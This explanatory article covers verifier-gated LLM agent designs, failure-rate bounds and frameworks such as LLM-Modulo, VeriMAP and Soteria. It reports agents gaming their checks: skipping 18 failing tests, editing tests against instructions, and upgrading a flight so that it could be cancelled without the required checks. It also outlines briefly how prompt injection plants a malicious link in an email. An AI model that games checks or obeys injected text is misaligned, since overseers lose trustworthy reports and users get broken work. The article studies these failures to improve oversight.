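# Planners, executors and verifiers in LLM agents, and how failure-rate bounds set their autonomy

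## Background: LLM agents, automatic checks and failure rates

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a surrounding program called the harness carries it out with a tool (a web search, a file edit, a shell command), and the model uses the result to choose its next action. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, distinguishes agents from single prompts and fixed workflows by this loop, which lets the system try something, see that it did not work and try something else. Claude Code and Codex, coding tools from the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, are harnesses, and each can work with models from more than one company.

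An agent that works for hours saves little labour if a person has to check everything it did. Many systems therefore use automatic checks to decide which work can proceed. How far a person can leave such a system alone depends on how often work that passes the checks is still wrong, and on how well that rate is known.

### The parts of the system

A planner turns a goal into steps or subtasks. An executor carries out a step by calling tools or writing code. A verifier is an automatic check that accepts or rejects a plan, an action or a finished result based on a specification, which is a written or coded statement of what counts as correct. A gate is a point in the system that work cannot pass unless the verifier accepts it. Without a gate, the verifier's result is only advisory, so work that fails the check can still go through, perhaps with a warning.

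Planner, executor and verifier are roles, and one model can fill several of them. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends a design in which a strong model writes the whole plan in advance, and the executor can be a smaller model or ordinary code that maps each step to a function call. The verifier in this design is optional, may be a person, and inspects the plan before anything runs. Other systems put the check at the end. Anthropic has used much the same division of roles, with a planner, a "generator" and an "evaluator", for coding sessions that last several hours. When a gate does not accept a task, the system can try again or escalate, which means passing the task to a person or a stronger check.

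Most of the evidence on such systems comes from software. Reid and colleagues call software engineering something of an exception, because a program can check the output and errors show up quickly. In law, however, a qualified practitioner has to do the checking.

### An example: upgrading a library

Almost all software depends on libraries, packages of code that other people wrote and continue to change. When a new version of a library removes or renames a function, programs that call the old one break. Suppose an agent must move a code repository from version 1 of a library to version 2 without changing what the program does. The repository already has tests, which run pieces of the code and compare the results with expected ones. These tests are the verifier, and the gate is a rule that keeps the upgrade out of the main copy of the code until every test passes.

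In this example, the plan is to install version 2, find every call to a function that changed, rewrite those calls, and run the tests. Rewriting the calls in one file is a step. An acceptance happens when the tests pass and the upgrade is adopted. It is a false acceptance if the program is broken anyway, perhaps in code that no test covers. A wrong rejection happens when a correct upgrade fails a test.

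Companies already sell agents that repair code broken by library updates. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* (2026) describes agents that read a security alert about a library, propose a fix and try to repair any tests that the new version breaks. The agents submit their work as drafts for the repository's owners to compare and merge. GitLab (2026) offers a similar agent. When a version change makes the automatic checks fail, it reads the errors and the library's list of changes, then commits repairs.

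In *Using Copilot Agent Mode to Automate Library Migration*, Almeida, Xavier and Valente (2025) had an agent move ten Python applications from version 1 to version 2 of SQLAlchemy, a database library. The prompt told the agent to write a to-do list and then work through it. Whenever the agent stopped to ask something, the researchers answered "keep going". Only two of the ten applications passed all their tests afterwards, though the model was GPT-4o, which is now well out of date. In one application, 19 tests did not pass. The agent had set 18 of them to be skipped, and they failed when the researchers switched them back on. An automatic check that counts only failed tests would have missed those 18.

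Both kinds of verifier error occur in real upgrades. *RepoRescue* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to repair old repositories that no longer worked on current versions of Python or Java, and used each repository's original tests as the check. Such tests can falsely accept a broken repair. PyCG, a tool that maps which functions in a program call which others, has 29 unit tests, but they miss a crash that occurs when another program uses PyCG in the ordinary way on a recent version of Python. The tests can also wrongly reject a good repair. In the repository cerberus, the source code and tests both referred to a module that no longer exists. An agent could sensibly move the source code to the modern replacement, but the old test would still fail because it refers to the missing module.

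### Four rates

Four numbers describe how an agent and its verifier perform together. The solve rate, p, is the probability that one attempt at a task is correct. The true acceptance rate, τ (tau), is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct attempt. The false acceptance rate, f, is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong one. The residual failure rate is the share of accepted attempts that are wrong.

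In an example with invented counts, someone has reviewed 100 attempted upgrades carefully enough to know which are correct.

| | Tests accept | Tests reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade is correct | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Upgrade is wrong | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

The solve rate is 70 out of 100, or 70%. The tests accept 63 of the 70 correct upgrades, so τ is 90%. They also accept 6 of the 30 wrong ones, so f is 20%. Of the 69 accepted upgrades, 6 are wrong, so the residual failure rate is about 8.7%.

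Both f and the residual failure rate count the same 6 upgrades, but f divides them by all the wrong attempts, while the residual failure rate divides them by all the accepted ones. The residual failure rate therefore depends on the agent as well as on the tests. If a weaker agent with a solve rate of 30% faces the same tests, they will accept 27 correct upgrades and 14 wrong ones, so about a third of the accepted work will be wrong.

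Researchers use several names for these quantities. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses p for the solver's accuracy, τ for the true positive rate and f for the false positive rate. It also uses precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. The residual failure rate is one minus precision.

Measured values of τ and f vary widely. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write verifiers for 222 agent tasks, then ran the verifiers on solutions the researchers had already labelled. Depending on the model, τ ranged from 21% to 70% and f from about 4% to 21%. The verifiers were mostly too strict, and those for coding tasks accepted only about 40% of correct solutions on average. Tests written by people can be far too lenient. In *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?*, Hejderup and Gousios (2021) planted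 simple faults in the libraries that some 260 Java projects used, producing over a million artificial bad updates. On average, the projects' own tests caught 47% of the faults in direct dependencies and 35% of those in indirect ones, so f would be above one half for that kind of error. This is only a rough guide to f in the example, because an agent's mistakes need not resemble planted faults.

While an agent is in use, only the bottom row of the table is visible, which shows that 69 upgrades passed and 31 did not. Splitting the 69 into 63 and 6 requires better evidence than the tests provide, such as an expert's review, more thorough tests or months of user complaints.

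### What counts as a failure

A failure is an attempt that violates the specification, either in its result or in how it reaches that result. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) stresses the second kind, and counts unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe tool use as failures alongside wrong outcomes. It does not count a handoff to a person as a failure when the system recognises that it lacks the basis for an answer. Such a handoff takes someone's time but puts no bad work into use.

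In the library example, the specification is the instruction that the program work with version 2 and do what it did before. The tests cover only the parts of this that someone thought to write down, so the failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Lin and colleagues examined 34 unmaintained Python repositories whose original tests passed after an agent's repair. Seven still failed when the researchers used the software in a realistic way, a residual failure rate of 21%. In five more, the repair had introduced a new fault that the tests missed, and counting those brings the rate to 35%. Another five showed little evidence of a repair, in some cases because the agent had changed nothing relevant to the problem. If success requires proof of a genuine repair, the rate is 50%. With 34 cases none of these percentages is precise, but they differ because the definition of failure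 changes, not because of chance.

### Why the rate does not belong to the model

A failure rate describes an agent (a model together with its harness) doing a particular kind of task under particular conditions, rather than the model alone. The rate can change if the agent, the kind of task or the conditions change.

The kind of task can matter most to an agent's failure rate. Among the repositories that Lin and colleagues sorted by difficulty, Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, got the tests to pass on 47 of the 60 that needed only a local change within one file. It succeeded on 2 of the 14 where several interacting parts of the code had to change together. An average over both groups represents neither accurately, and it would greatly overstate the success rate for a team whose upgrades are mostly hard. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly notes that an agent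 might succeed 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another, and that a task that passes in one run may fail in the next.

The harness matters too, so the model's name alone does not tell a user how well it will write verifiers. Yin and colleagues scored verifier-writing on a scale where 100 is perfect and a verifier that always gives the same answer gets 0. Moving Claude Opus 4.8 from a common harness to its maker's own, Claude Code, raised its score from 54 to 66. Moving GPT-5.6-sol from the common harness to its maker's own, Codex, cut its score from 53 to 26. The harnesses also differed in settings such as how much reasoning the model does, so the comparison does not show what caused the changes.

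Success rates also depend on the conditions an agent runs under, including what it is permitted to do. Lin and colleagues told agents not to edit the tests, but some did anyway. With only that instruction in place, GLM-5 got the tests to pass in 51% of the Python repositories and Kimi K2.5 in 45%, both in Claude Code. When the researchers blocked such edits, GLM-5 fell to 30% and Kimi only to 42%, reversing their order. Computing resources, mainly memory and processing power, also have an effect. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers varied only these resources and kept the model, harness and tasks fixed. The success rate on a set of terminal tasks was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limit than with the tightest one.

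To be testable, a claim such as "this model fails 5% of the time" therefore has to specify its conditions, as in "when this model runs in this harness without permission to edit tests, 5% of its accepted upgrades in our Python repositories are failures". Pan and colleagues add that evidence for such a claim holds only for the exact configuration that produced it. After a change to the model, the prompt, a tool or the workflow, the affected parts need testing again.

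### The bound, and when a person must look

Nobody observes the true failure rate, only a count of failures in some sample. A useful claim about it therefore needs two numbers, a limit r and a degree of doubt ε (epsilon):

P(failure rate > r) < ε

Under a failure-rate bound, the chance that the failure rate is higher than r is less than ε. For example, if the bound is on the residual failure rate, with r at 1% and ε at 5%, there is less than a 5% chance that more than one in a hundred accepted upgrades is wrong. Only testing can establish such a bound, and a smaller r or ε requires more of it.

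The residual failure rate is the right rate to bound because accepted work is what takes effect. For example, one agent might get 90% of upgrades right with no gate, while another gets only 40% right but works behind strict tests that accept 90% of correct upgrades (τ) and 1% of wrong ones (f). The first agent would score far higher on a benchmark, but one in ten of its upgrades goes in broken, and somebody has to check them all to find the broken ones. Out of 1,000 attempts by the second agent, the tests accept 360 correct upgrades and 6 wrong ones, a residual failure rate of 1.6%. A team that can tolerate that rate doesn't need to read every accepted upgrade, but it has 634 rejected attempts to retry or finish by hand.

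A benchmark average also does not show which tasks an agent fails on. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. If all of an agent's bad upgrades involve one particular library, a person needs to review only the upgrades involving that library, but if any upgrade could be bad, the person has to review them all. The average also does not separate minor failures, such as a misplaced comma, from serious ones, such as a deleted database.

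Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents should have to be more reliable as they gain autonomy, meaning how much they may do before a person must approve, review or take over. Coding assistants spread widely while still quite unreliable, because programmers read their suggestions before using them. With that review, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant. Without it, every failure that the automatic checks miss goes straight into the program.

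## How the planner, the executor and the verifier work together

Most systems that combine a planner, an executor and a verifier run some version of the loop below. The limits of five plans and three attempts are only examples.

```
feedback = none
repeat up to 5 times:
    plan = planner(goal, feedback)
    if plan_gate rejects the plan:
        feedback = the critique
        start again with a new plan

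    for each step in the plan:
        repeat up to 3 times:
            executor works on the step, using feedback
                (action_gate checks each action before it runs)
            if result_gate accepts the result:
                commit it and go to the next step
            feedback = the critique
        after 3 rejections, start again with a new plan

    if result_gate accepts the finished work:
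        deliver it and stop
    feedback = the critique

escalate to a person
```

In the library upgrade, the planner's first plan might cover only the main program, although a backup script also uses the library. A plan gate checks the plan against a list of all files that import the library, rejects it and names the missing script. The planner adds a step for the script, and the new plan passes. The executor then rewrites the calls in one file, but two tests fail. It receives the error messages and tries again. This time the tests pass, and the system commits the change so that later steps can build on it. After the last step, the whole test suite passes and the system merges the upgrade.

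When a step fails, the executor may have done it badly or the planner may have specified the wrong step, and the system often cannot determine which. The loop above treats the first two failures as execution errors and the third as a planning error. Replanning is also risky, because a new plan may start again from the first step. Repeating the earlier steps is harmless if they only calculated something, but if one of them charged a customer's card, the customer may pay twice.

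*Managing the Stochastic* (Thompson, 2025) formalizes this loop for coding. Each step has a condition for starting and a "guard" that checks the output. The workflow advances only when the guard accepts it. After a rejection, the rejected attempt and the reasons go into the model's next prompt. Ordinary code controls when the workflow advances, so the model cannot advance it by declaring the work finished. Thompson tested the scheme on three coding tasks with 13 small models. Among the models that could follow instructions, success rates rose by up to 66 percentage points, with 1.2 to 2.1 times as much computation.

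### Three places for a gate

A gate before execution can use the goal, the plan and the tool descriptions, but no results, because nothing has run yet. It can catch a missing step, a wrong order or a forbidden tool. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an airline's agent plans to cancel a reservation. The airline forbids this once the customer has flown any part of the trip. The plan includes steps to look up the reservation and calculate its age, but none to check for flown segments, and a program can find that omission from the plan alone. Rejecting the plan loses only the time needed to write another, since the agent has not yet changed anything.

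A plan gate cannot catch mistakes that depend on what the agent will find later, such as a function that behaves differently from its documentation. It is also hard to tell from a plan whether it will work. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had a language model score plans for ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent must find and move objects. The correlation between a plan's score and the agent's success was never above 0.18. A plan gate is therefore more likely to work if it enforces definite rules than if it asks a model whether the plan looks good.

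A gate before each action has more information, because it receives the exact call that the executor is about to make, with its arguments, and the results of every earlier call. It can block the cancellation if no earlier call has confirmed that the trip is unflown, regardless of the plan. But it runs before the action's effect is known, and it lets through any call the rules permit, even one that is wrong for the task, such as cancelling the wrong one of a customer's two reservations. A gate also has trouble enforcing rules that require a later action. One of the rules that He and colleagues use requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. No single action breaks this rule, since the agent might still read the file at the next step, so only a check of the whole plan or of the finished record can enforce it.

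A gate after execution can run tests on the result itself, so it is the best place to find faulty code, and it keeps a bad result from reaching the next step. It may still miss problems in the steps the agent took. In one of the airline tasks, an agent based on GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it and a second reservation without the required checks. The benchmark gave full marks because the database ended up in the expected state.

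The result gate also comes too late for irreversible actions, because rejecting a step's result does not recall an email or restore a deleted database. The last useful check comes before the action. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend that the agent pause at that point for a person's approval of actions such as financial transactions, writes to a production database and important emails.

Software teams can often avoid the problem by having the agent work on a copy. In the library example, everything the agent does to its own copy of the repository is reversible, and the first step with outside consequences is the merge into the main code. The tests then act as a result gate for the upgrade and an action gate for the merge. This works only while the agent's steps affect nothing outside the copy. If the upgrade includes a script that converts the live database to a new format, tests on the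 copied code don't protect the data.

### LLM-Modulo: a model proposes and critics test

Much of this design goes back to LLM-Modulo, a framework for planning problems. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed it. A language model writes a candidate plan, and a bank of external critics tests it. "Hard" critics check correctness, such as whether each action is possible at its point in the plan or whether a trip stays within budget. "Soft" critics judge matters such as style, and may themselves be language models. Many critics can read only a formal notation, so a translator, often also a language model, converts the plan for them. A controller combines the critiques into a new prompt, and the loop repeats until the plan passes every hard critic or the loop reaches its limit.

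People have a deliberately small role. Experts help build the domain model that the critics rely on, once per domain, and users help complete the description of each problem. Kambhampati and colleagues don't have people correct plans inside the loop, because that would take too much of their time and because someone who keeps prompting until the answer is right may be supplying the answer without noticing.

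In this framework, a planning system is sound if every plan it returns is correct, and complete if it finds a correct plan whenever one exists. Soundness comes from the critics. If they never accept a plan that breaks the specification, the false acceptance rate f is zero, and so is the residual failure rate, however poor the model is. A worse model only makes the system return fewer plans. Completeness depends on the generator, because the critics can only choose among the plans it produces. The critics can also make the system incomplete by rejecting a correct plan.

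In early tests on Blocks World, a classic puzzle about restacking blocks, GPT-4 alone solved about a third of 600 problems. With VAL, a program that checks plans against a formal description of the possible actions, as the critic, success reached 82% within 15 rounds. The same setup reached 70% in a logistics domain, but only about 10% in a version of Blocks World with misleading names for the actions and objects, because the model seldom proposed anything close to a working plan. Even there, every plan the system returned was correct by VAL's rules.

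The evidence for the title's claim that language models can't plan comes from models that are now several generations old. The argument about soundness doesn't depend on that claim, because it holds for a generator of any quality. It does require a sound critic, and in most domains later work has had to use critics that fall short of soundness ("What different verifiers can check and how they err" covers the error rates).

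In a follow-up, *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) tested the framework on four kinds of scheduling problem. In Travel Planner, the model must produce an itinerary with flights, meals and lodging. In Trip Planning it orders visits to several cities, in Meeting Planning it schedules meetings with as many friends as possible in a day, and in Calendar Scheduling it finds a time that suits everyone. The table gives the share of problems solved with a single prompt and with up to ten rounds of LLM-Modulo.

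| Domain (number of problems) | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel Planner (180) | 2.8% → 15.0% | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% |
| Trip Planning (1,600) | 6.2% → 12.1% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
| Meeting Planning (1,000) | 32.8% → 51.9% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
| Calendar Scheduling (1,000) | 36.9% → 61.6% | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

These figures come from older models, but they show how a loop with good critics performs in practice. Success rose in every case, yet in Travel Planner the best system still returned no valid plan for three quarters of the requests. On the 200 hardest Trip Planning problems, with ten cities each, the loop raised the number GPT-4o solved from 0 to 6. Gundawar and colleagues took the critics from the benchmarks' own checking code, an advantage that most real tasks lack.

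Even so, the guarantee covers only what the critics test. In Meeting Planning, they check only the plan's format and whether each meeting is feasible, so a plan that meets two friends when it could have met five would pass. The Calendar Scheduling benchmark instead rejected some correct answers, because it accepted only one reference answer even when a problem had several valid ones. Gundawar and colleagues had to rewrite the check to fix this.

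They also varied the critique, using GPT-4o-mini on the calendar problems. Telling the model only that its proposal did not work gave consistently worse results than listing the errors, but naming just the first error did about as well as naming all of them. In Travel Planner, removing options that the critics had already ruled out, such as a flat with a seven-night minimum for a five-night stay, raised GPT-4o's success rate from 21% to 36%. "Retrying until the verifier accepts: what it can and cannot achieve" discusses how much further rounds can improve such a system.

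### VeriMAP: the planner writes the checks

In LLM-Modulo, somebody has to supply the critics. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, EACL 2026) describes VeriMAP, a system in which the planner supplies them. The planner divides a task into subtasks and specifies each one's dependencies, inputs and outputs. For every subtask it also writes "verification functions", which are either short Python programs or instructions for a language model acting as judge. A subtask passes only if its output satisfies all of them. The executor can attempt each subtask up to three times, and the system can go through up to five rounds of planning, each starting from the beginning.

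The executor can be a small, cheap model because it works on one subtask at a time and never receives the overall task. The instructions and checks must therefore give it any information it needs about the larger goal. One mathematics competition problem asks for every value of x that cannot solve a certain equation for any value of a. An executor rearranges the equation into a fraction equal to a, finds that the denominator is zero at 2 and −2, and answers with both. But at −2 the numerator is also zero, and the original equation holds for every a. A check on the last subtask substitutes each answer into the original equation, rejects −2 and returns the reason, and the executor gives the correct answer, 2, on its next attempt. A more general verifier, which checked the answers only against the subtask's instructions, accepted both values.

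Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with a single ReAct ("reason and act") agent, which has the same tools but chooses one action at a time. The table gives the ReAct agent's success rate, then VeriMAP's with the same model as its planner. VeriMAP's executor was always GPT-4o-mini.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | 36.5% → 40.5% | 39.2% → 40.5% | 27.8% → 32.4% |
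| HumanEval (simpler programming) | 90.2% → 93.9% | 95.5% → 89.0% | 95.7% → 87.6% |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 40.8% → 41.2% | 58.6% → 68.4% | 34.2% → 47.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.8% → 93.6% | 95.6% → 95.6% | 61.4% → 95.6% |
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news articles) | 68.4% → 78.2% | 31.8% → 55.8% | 84.4% → 64.6% |

Xu and colleagues lead with gains of 4.05 points on BigCodeBench-Hard and 9.8 points on Olympiads, which come from different planners. The BigCodeBench-Hard gain is with GPT-4.1 and amounts to three more problems out of 74. The Olympiads gain is with o3, and it falls to 0.4 points with GPT-4.1. The largest gain in the table, on GSM8K with Claude Sonnet 4, is mostly due to a ReAct prompt that did not suit the model.

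VeriMAP also does worse than the single agent in several cases, mainly where that agent already scored above 80%. Writing a good plan with good checks can be harder than solving an easy problem. On the news questions, where checking mostly requires judgement, a plain language-model verifier beat VeriMAP's checks whether the planner was o3 or Claude Sonnet 4.

These results depend a good deal on replanning. When Xu and colleagues allowed GPT-4.1 only one plan, success on BigCodeBench-Hard fell from 40.5% to 31.1%, below that of the single agent. More planning does not fix a misread task, however, because the same model writes both the instructions and the checks. The executor may then do the wrong thing and still pass.

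### Soteria: checking the plan and then enforcing it

VeriMAP checks its work after each subtask, which is reasonable for mathematics and code, where an answer has no effect until someone uses it. An agent that cancels flights and issues refunds needs checks before it acts. Soteria (He et al.) has one check on the plan and another on each tool call.

The rules come from documents such as an airline's cancellation policy. A language model drafts them as logical formulas, and people then check the drafts against the policy and add what is missing. The formula for the flown-segments rule requires every call that cancels a reservation to follow a call that confirmed the reservation has no flown segments. Each tool also has a contract that states what must be true before a call and what will be true after it. Preparing the rules took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 98 formulas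 in all.

The planner writes its plan as a small program, with branches for different results. Dafny, a tool that proves properties of programs, then tries to establish three things:

- every call meets its tool's contract
- the plan cannot get stuck halfway
- every path through the plan obeys every rule

If a proof fails, the planner receives the error and tries again, up to eight times. The proofs hold only if the tools behave as their contracts state. The method also excludes plans with loops, because the proof has to go through the steps in a fixed order.

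In its normal mode, Soteria goes ahead with the best plan it has if some rules remain unproved after the last attempt. The plan check is therefore advisory, and a monitor enforces the rules by checking every tool call against them before the call runs. When the monitor blocks a call, the executor can consult the plan for a permitted way to continue. A strict mode runs only fully verified plans and allows only the actions that the plan provides for at that point. For example, if a customer who is cancelling one reservation also asks about another, strict mode blocks the harmless lookup, while the normal mode allows it.

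He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks, comparing it with the same models under no guardrail and under three existing guardrail systems. They counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. With Claude Opus 4.6, agents using Soteria succeeded on 88% of the airline tasks and 90% of the online shop tasks, compared with 56% and 46% for the best alternative. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, Soteria's success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternative. Agents using Soteria broke no rules, while those using the other guardrail systems broke at least one rule in 7% or more of the tasks in every setting.

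The monitor enforces the same formulas that He and colleagues used to count violations, which makes the count of zero less surprising than it looks. If a rule was missing from the list, the monitor could not block calls that broke it, and the count would not include them. The researchers also corrected some of the formulas and added others while auditing the results. The experiment does show that the agent remained useful with the rules enforced, at least in customer service. With no guardrail, Opus passed 23 of the shop's customers to a human agent, in some cases after gathering everything it needed to help them. A plan that named the next action prevented much of this needless escalation.

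On the third benchmark, 43 tasks with files, documents and terminals, the guardrail did reduce task completion. Opus completed 30% of the tasks without a guardrail and 19% with Soteria. If tasks completed with violations are excluded, the figure without a guardrail falls to 12%.

A further experiment on the airline tasks added Soteria's parts one at a time. GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations with an unchecked plan, 10 with a formally checked plan, 12 after a library of ready-made, verified procedures was added, and none after the monitor was added. The counts for Gemini 3 Flash were 27, 24, 22 and zero. With the library in place, 65 of 68 plans by GPT-5.4-mini passed the formal check, so most of its remaining violations probably happened because the executor departed from a good plan. He and colleagues did not test the monitor with an unchecked plan, so it is unclear how much the formal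 check adds once the monitor is there.

The gain in success is also less certain than the absence of violations. The main results come from one run per task. When He and colleagues repeated the airline tests five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight, Soteria succeeded on 50.8% of tasks and AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor, on 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria again had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run. Making a new plan at every turn of a conversation also raises the cost. With Opus, an airline task cost $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without a guardrail.

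### Planning first or deciding one action at a time

A ReAct agent has no plan that a gate could inspect. It can still have gates before its actions and after its results, but nobody can establish in advance that it will run the tests before merging, or that it will never touch the live database. A fixed plan makes it possible to check such things before the agent acts. A person can approve the whole plan at once, and the system can give each step only the tools it needs.

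A plan made in advance also gives some protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. Del Rosario and colleagues explain that the agent reads these instructions after the plan is complete, so they cannot add a step if the system enforces the plan. They can still corrupt the contents of a planned step. If the plan is to summarise a report and email the summary to the chief executive, hidden instructions in the report can make the agent put a malicious link in that email.

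The drawback of a fixed plan is its rigidity. Suppose that halfway through the library upgrade the tests reveal a plug-in that works only with version 1. A ReAct agent can look for a replacement at once, whereas an agent with a fixed plan has no step for this and can only fail or ask for a new plan. Branches in the plan help with problems that the planner foresaw. A ReAct agent, however, may keep repeating a failed action because it never considers the task as a whole.

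Oota and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, to compare these ways of working. Each figure is the share of issues the agent resolved.

| How the agent works | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time, no plan | 38.4% | 17.9% | 12.7% |
| Plan in the prompt, not enforced | 36.0% | 22.3% | 12.6% |
| Fixed plan, enforced | 37.2% | 30.3% | 24.7% |
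| Plan revised as results come in, enforced | 39.5% | 23.9% | 17.0% |
| Subgoals handed to separate workers | 44.2% | 33.0% | 29.0% |

Enforcing a plan helped the two weaker models a lot, and they did better with a fixed plan than with one that was constantly revised. DeepSeek, the strongest of the three, did about equally well with or without a plan until separate workers took over the subgoals (see "Coding agents that delegate to subagents"). In the simulated household, where the agent doesn't know in advance where things are, all three models did better when the plan was revised than when it was fixed (63% to 56% for DeepSeek). All three models are small or inexpensive, so the figures may not apply to the best current models.

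The second row of the table matters most for gates, because an agent that only has a plan in its prompt often does not follow it. On three of the four benchmarks that Oota and colleagues used, such agents carried out the steps of their plan in order in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. In the household tasks, hardly any runs followed a plan of eight or more steps. The measure is rough, since two human raters agreed only weakly on whether a run had followed its plan. Still, checking a plan gives little assurance about an executor that is free to ignore it, which fits the violations that remained in Soteria until the monitor was in place.

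Most practical systems fall between the extremes and revise the plan now and then, which raises the question of when. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, treat it as a matter of costs and benefits. A new plan is worth making when

expected gain from the new plan > cost of tokens + cost of delay + cost of instability

The last term covers the harm from changing course too often, such as switching back and forth between two subgoals. The gain from replanning grows as the old plan goes out of date, and it jumps after a surprise. In a graph-search puzzle and a game resembling Minecraft, Llama-3.3-70B did best when it planned every few steps, rather than before every action or never.

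By contrast, *PilotRL* (2025) found that an 8-billion-parameter model did best in a simple simulated world when it updated its plan at every step. Its success rate fell by about 15% when it updated the plan only every fifth step. But the model had been trained to replan at every step, so the comparison favours that schedule.

It may be better to replan when something unexpected happens than at a fixed interval. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that works alongside a partner and replans only when the partner's behaviour contradicts its expectations. In one setting it replanned twice per episode on average, compared with 43 times when replanning every ten steps and 119 times when a language model decided when to replan. All three methods earned about the same reward. Replanning less often saves computation, and in a system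 with a plan gate it also reduces the work of checking plans, since every new plan has to pass the gate and may need a person's approval.

Exploring the environment before planning can also help. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents completed more of their subgoals after exploring a website and making a new plan than they had with their first plan, although the new plans were less similar to human-written plans for the same tasks. For the library upgrade, the agent could install version 2 in a scratch copy and run the tests before planning. The planner would then start from a list of what breaks, and the plan gate could check that the plan deals with every item.

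## What different verifiers can check and how they err

How much a gate can guarantee depends on its verifier. A verifier is sound if it never accepts work that violates its specification, so its false acceptance rate f is zero. It is complete if it accepts all work that meets the specification, so its true acceptance rate τ is 100%. Either property is easy to get alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Having both is often impossible. Rice's theorem, from the theory of computation, implies that for most questions about what a program will do when it runs, no tool can give the correct answer for every program. Practical tools therefore accept some bad work, reject some good work or sometimes fail to reach a verdict.

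Soundness is also relative to the specification. If the specification for the library upgrade requires only that every call use a function that exists in version 2, a sound verifier can accept a program that calls the wrong function throughout. The verifier's f is zero when measured against the written specification, but it may be high when measured against what the user wanted.

The table shows what different kinds of verifier might do in the library upgrade.

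| Verifier | What it could check | Bad work it might accept | Good work it might reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A rewritten function gives the same result as the old one for every input | A function that matches a badly written definition of "same result" | A correct function for which nobody has found a proof |
| Model checker | The database conversion never runs before the backup | A plan with a risky step that the model leaves out | A safe plan, if the model allows events that can't happen |
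| Type checker | Every call passes the kinds of value that version 2 expects | A call to a function that now sorts its results differently | A correct call with types too complicated for the tool |
| Tests | The program gives the expected results on chosen inputs | A program that crashes on any other input | A repair that breaks an outdated test |
| Rule engine | The agent never edits the tests or the live database | A harmful action that no rule mentions | A harmless action that a broad rule forbids |
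| Learned scorer | The change resembles past upgrades labelled correct | A familiar-looking change with an unusual fault | A correct but unusual change |
| LLM judge | The change appears to do what the user asked | A plausible change that does something else | A correct change with an unfamiliar method |

### Proof checkers and model checkers

A proof checker such as Lean takes a formal statement and a proof, and checks that each step of the proof follows from the axioms or earlier steps. If the proof passes, the statement holds for every case it covers, including inputs that nobody thought to test. The check is usually quick, and most of the work is in writing the statement and finding the proof. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes a system that completed 86% of the proofs in a benchmark of Dafny programs.

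A proof checker's false acceptances come mostly from the statement being proved. *Grading the Graders* (2026) makes this point about a scheme that uses Lean to check a language model's reasoning step by step. Lean checks the proofs, but the language model writes the statements and chooses which cases to cover.

A model checker takes a description of a system's possible states and the moves between them, along with a property such as "the backup always comes before the conversion". Without needing a proof, it searches for a sequence of moves that breaks the property. If it finds one, it returns it as a counterexample, which an agent can use to repair its plan. If an exhaustive search finds none, the property holds for the system as described.

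The main difficulty is the number of states, which can double with each yes-or-no fact in the description. Thirty such facts allow more than a billion combinations. Some model checkers search only sequences up to a fixed length, so passing does not rule out errors in longer ones. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing formal verification systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a coding agent may take hundreds.

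### Type checkers and static analysis

Static analysis examines code without running it. The most familiar example is the type checker, which confirms that each function receives and returns the kinds of value it declares. When a sound type checker passes a program, it rules out one class of error on every path through the code, even paths that no test reaches. The check typically takes seconds and needs only the code and its type declarations. Python's type checkers are not sound, because they accept values whose type nobody declared.

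Static analysis also works on an agent's workflow if the workflow is fixed in advance. AgentProof, one of the systems in the survey, treats a workflow as a graph of steps and checks it for structural defects and broken rules. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule about human approval. The check took less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. The check can't cover steps that an agent makes up while it runs.

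### Tests

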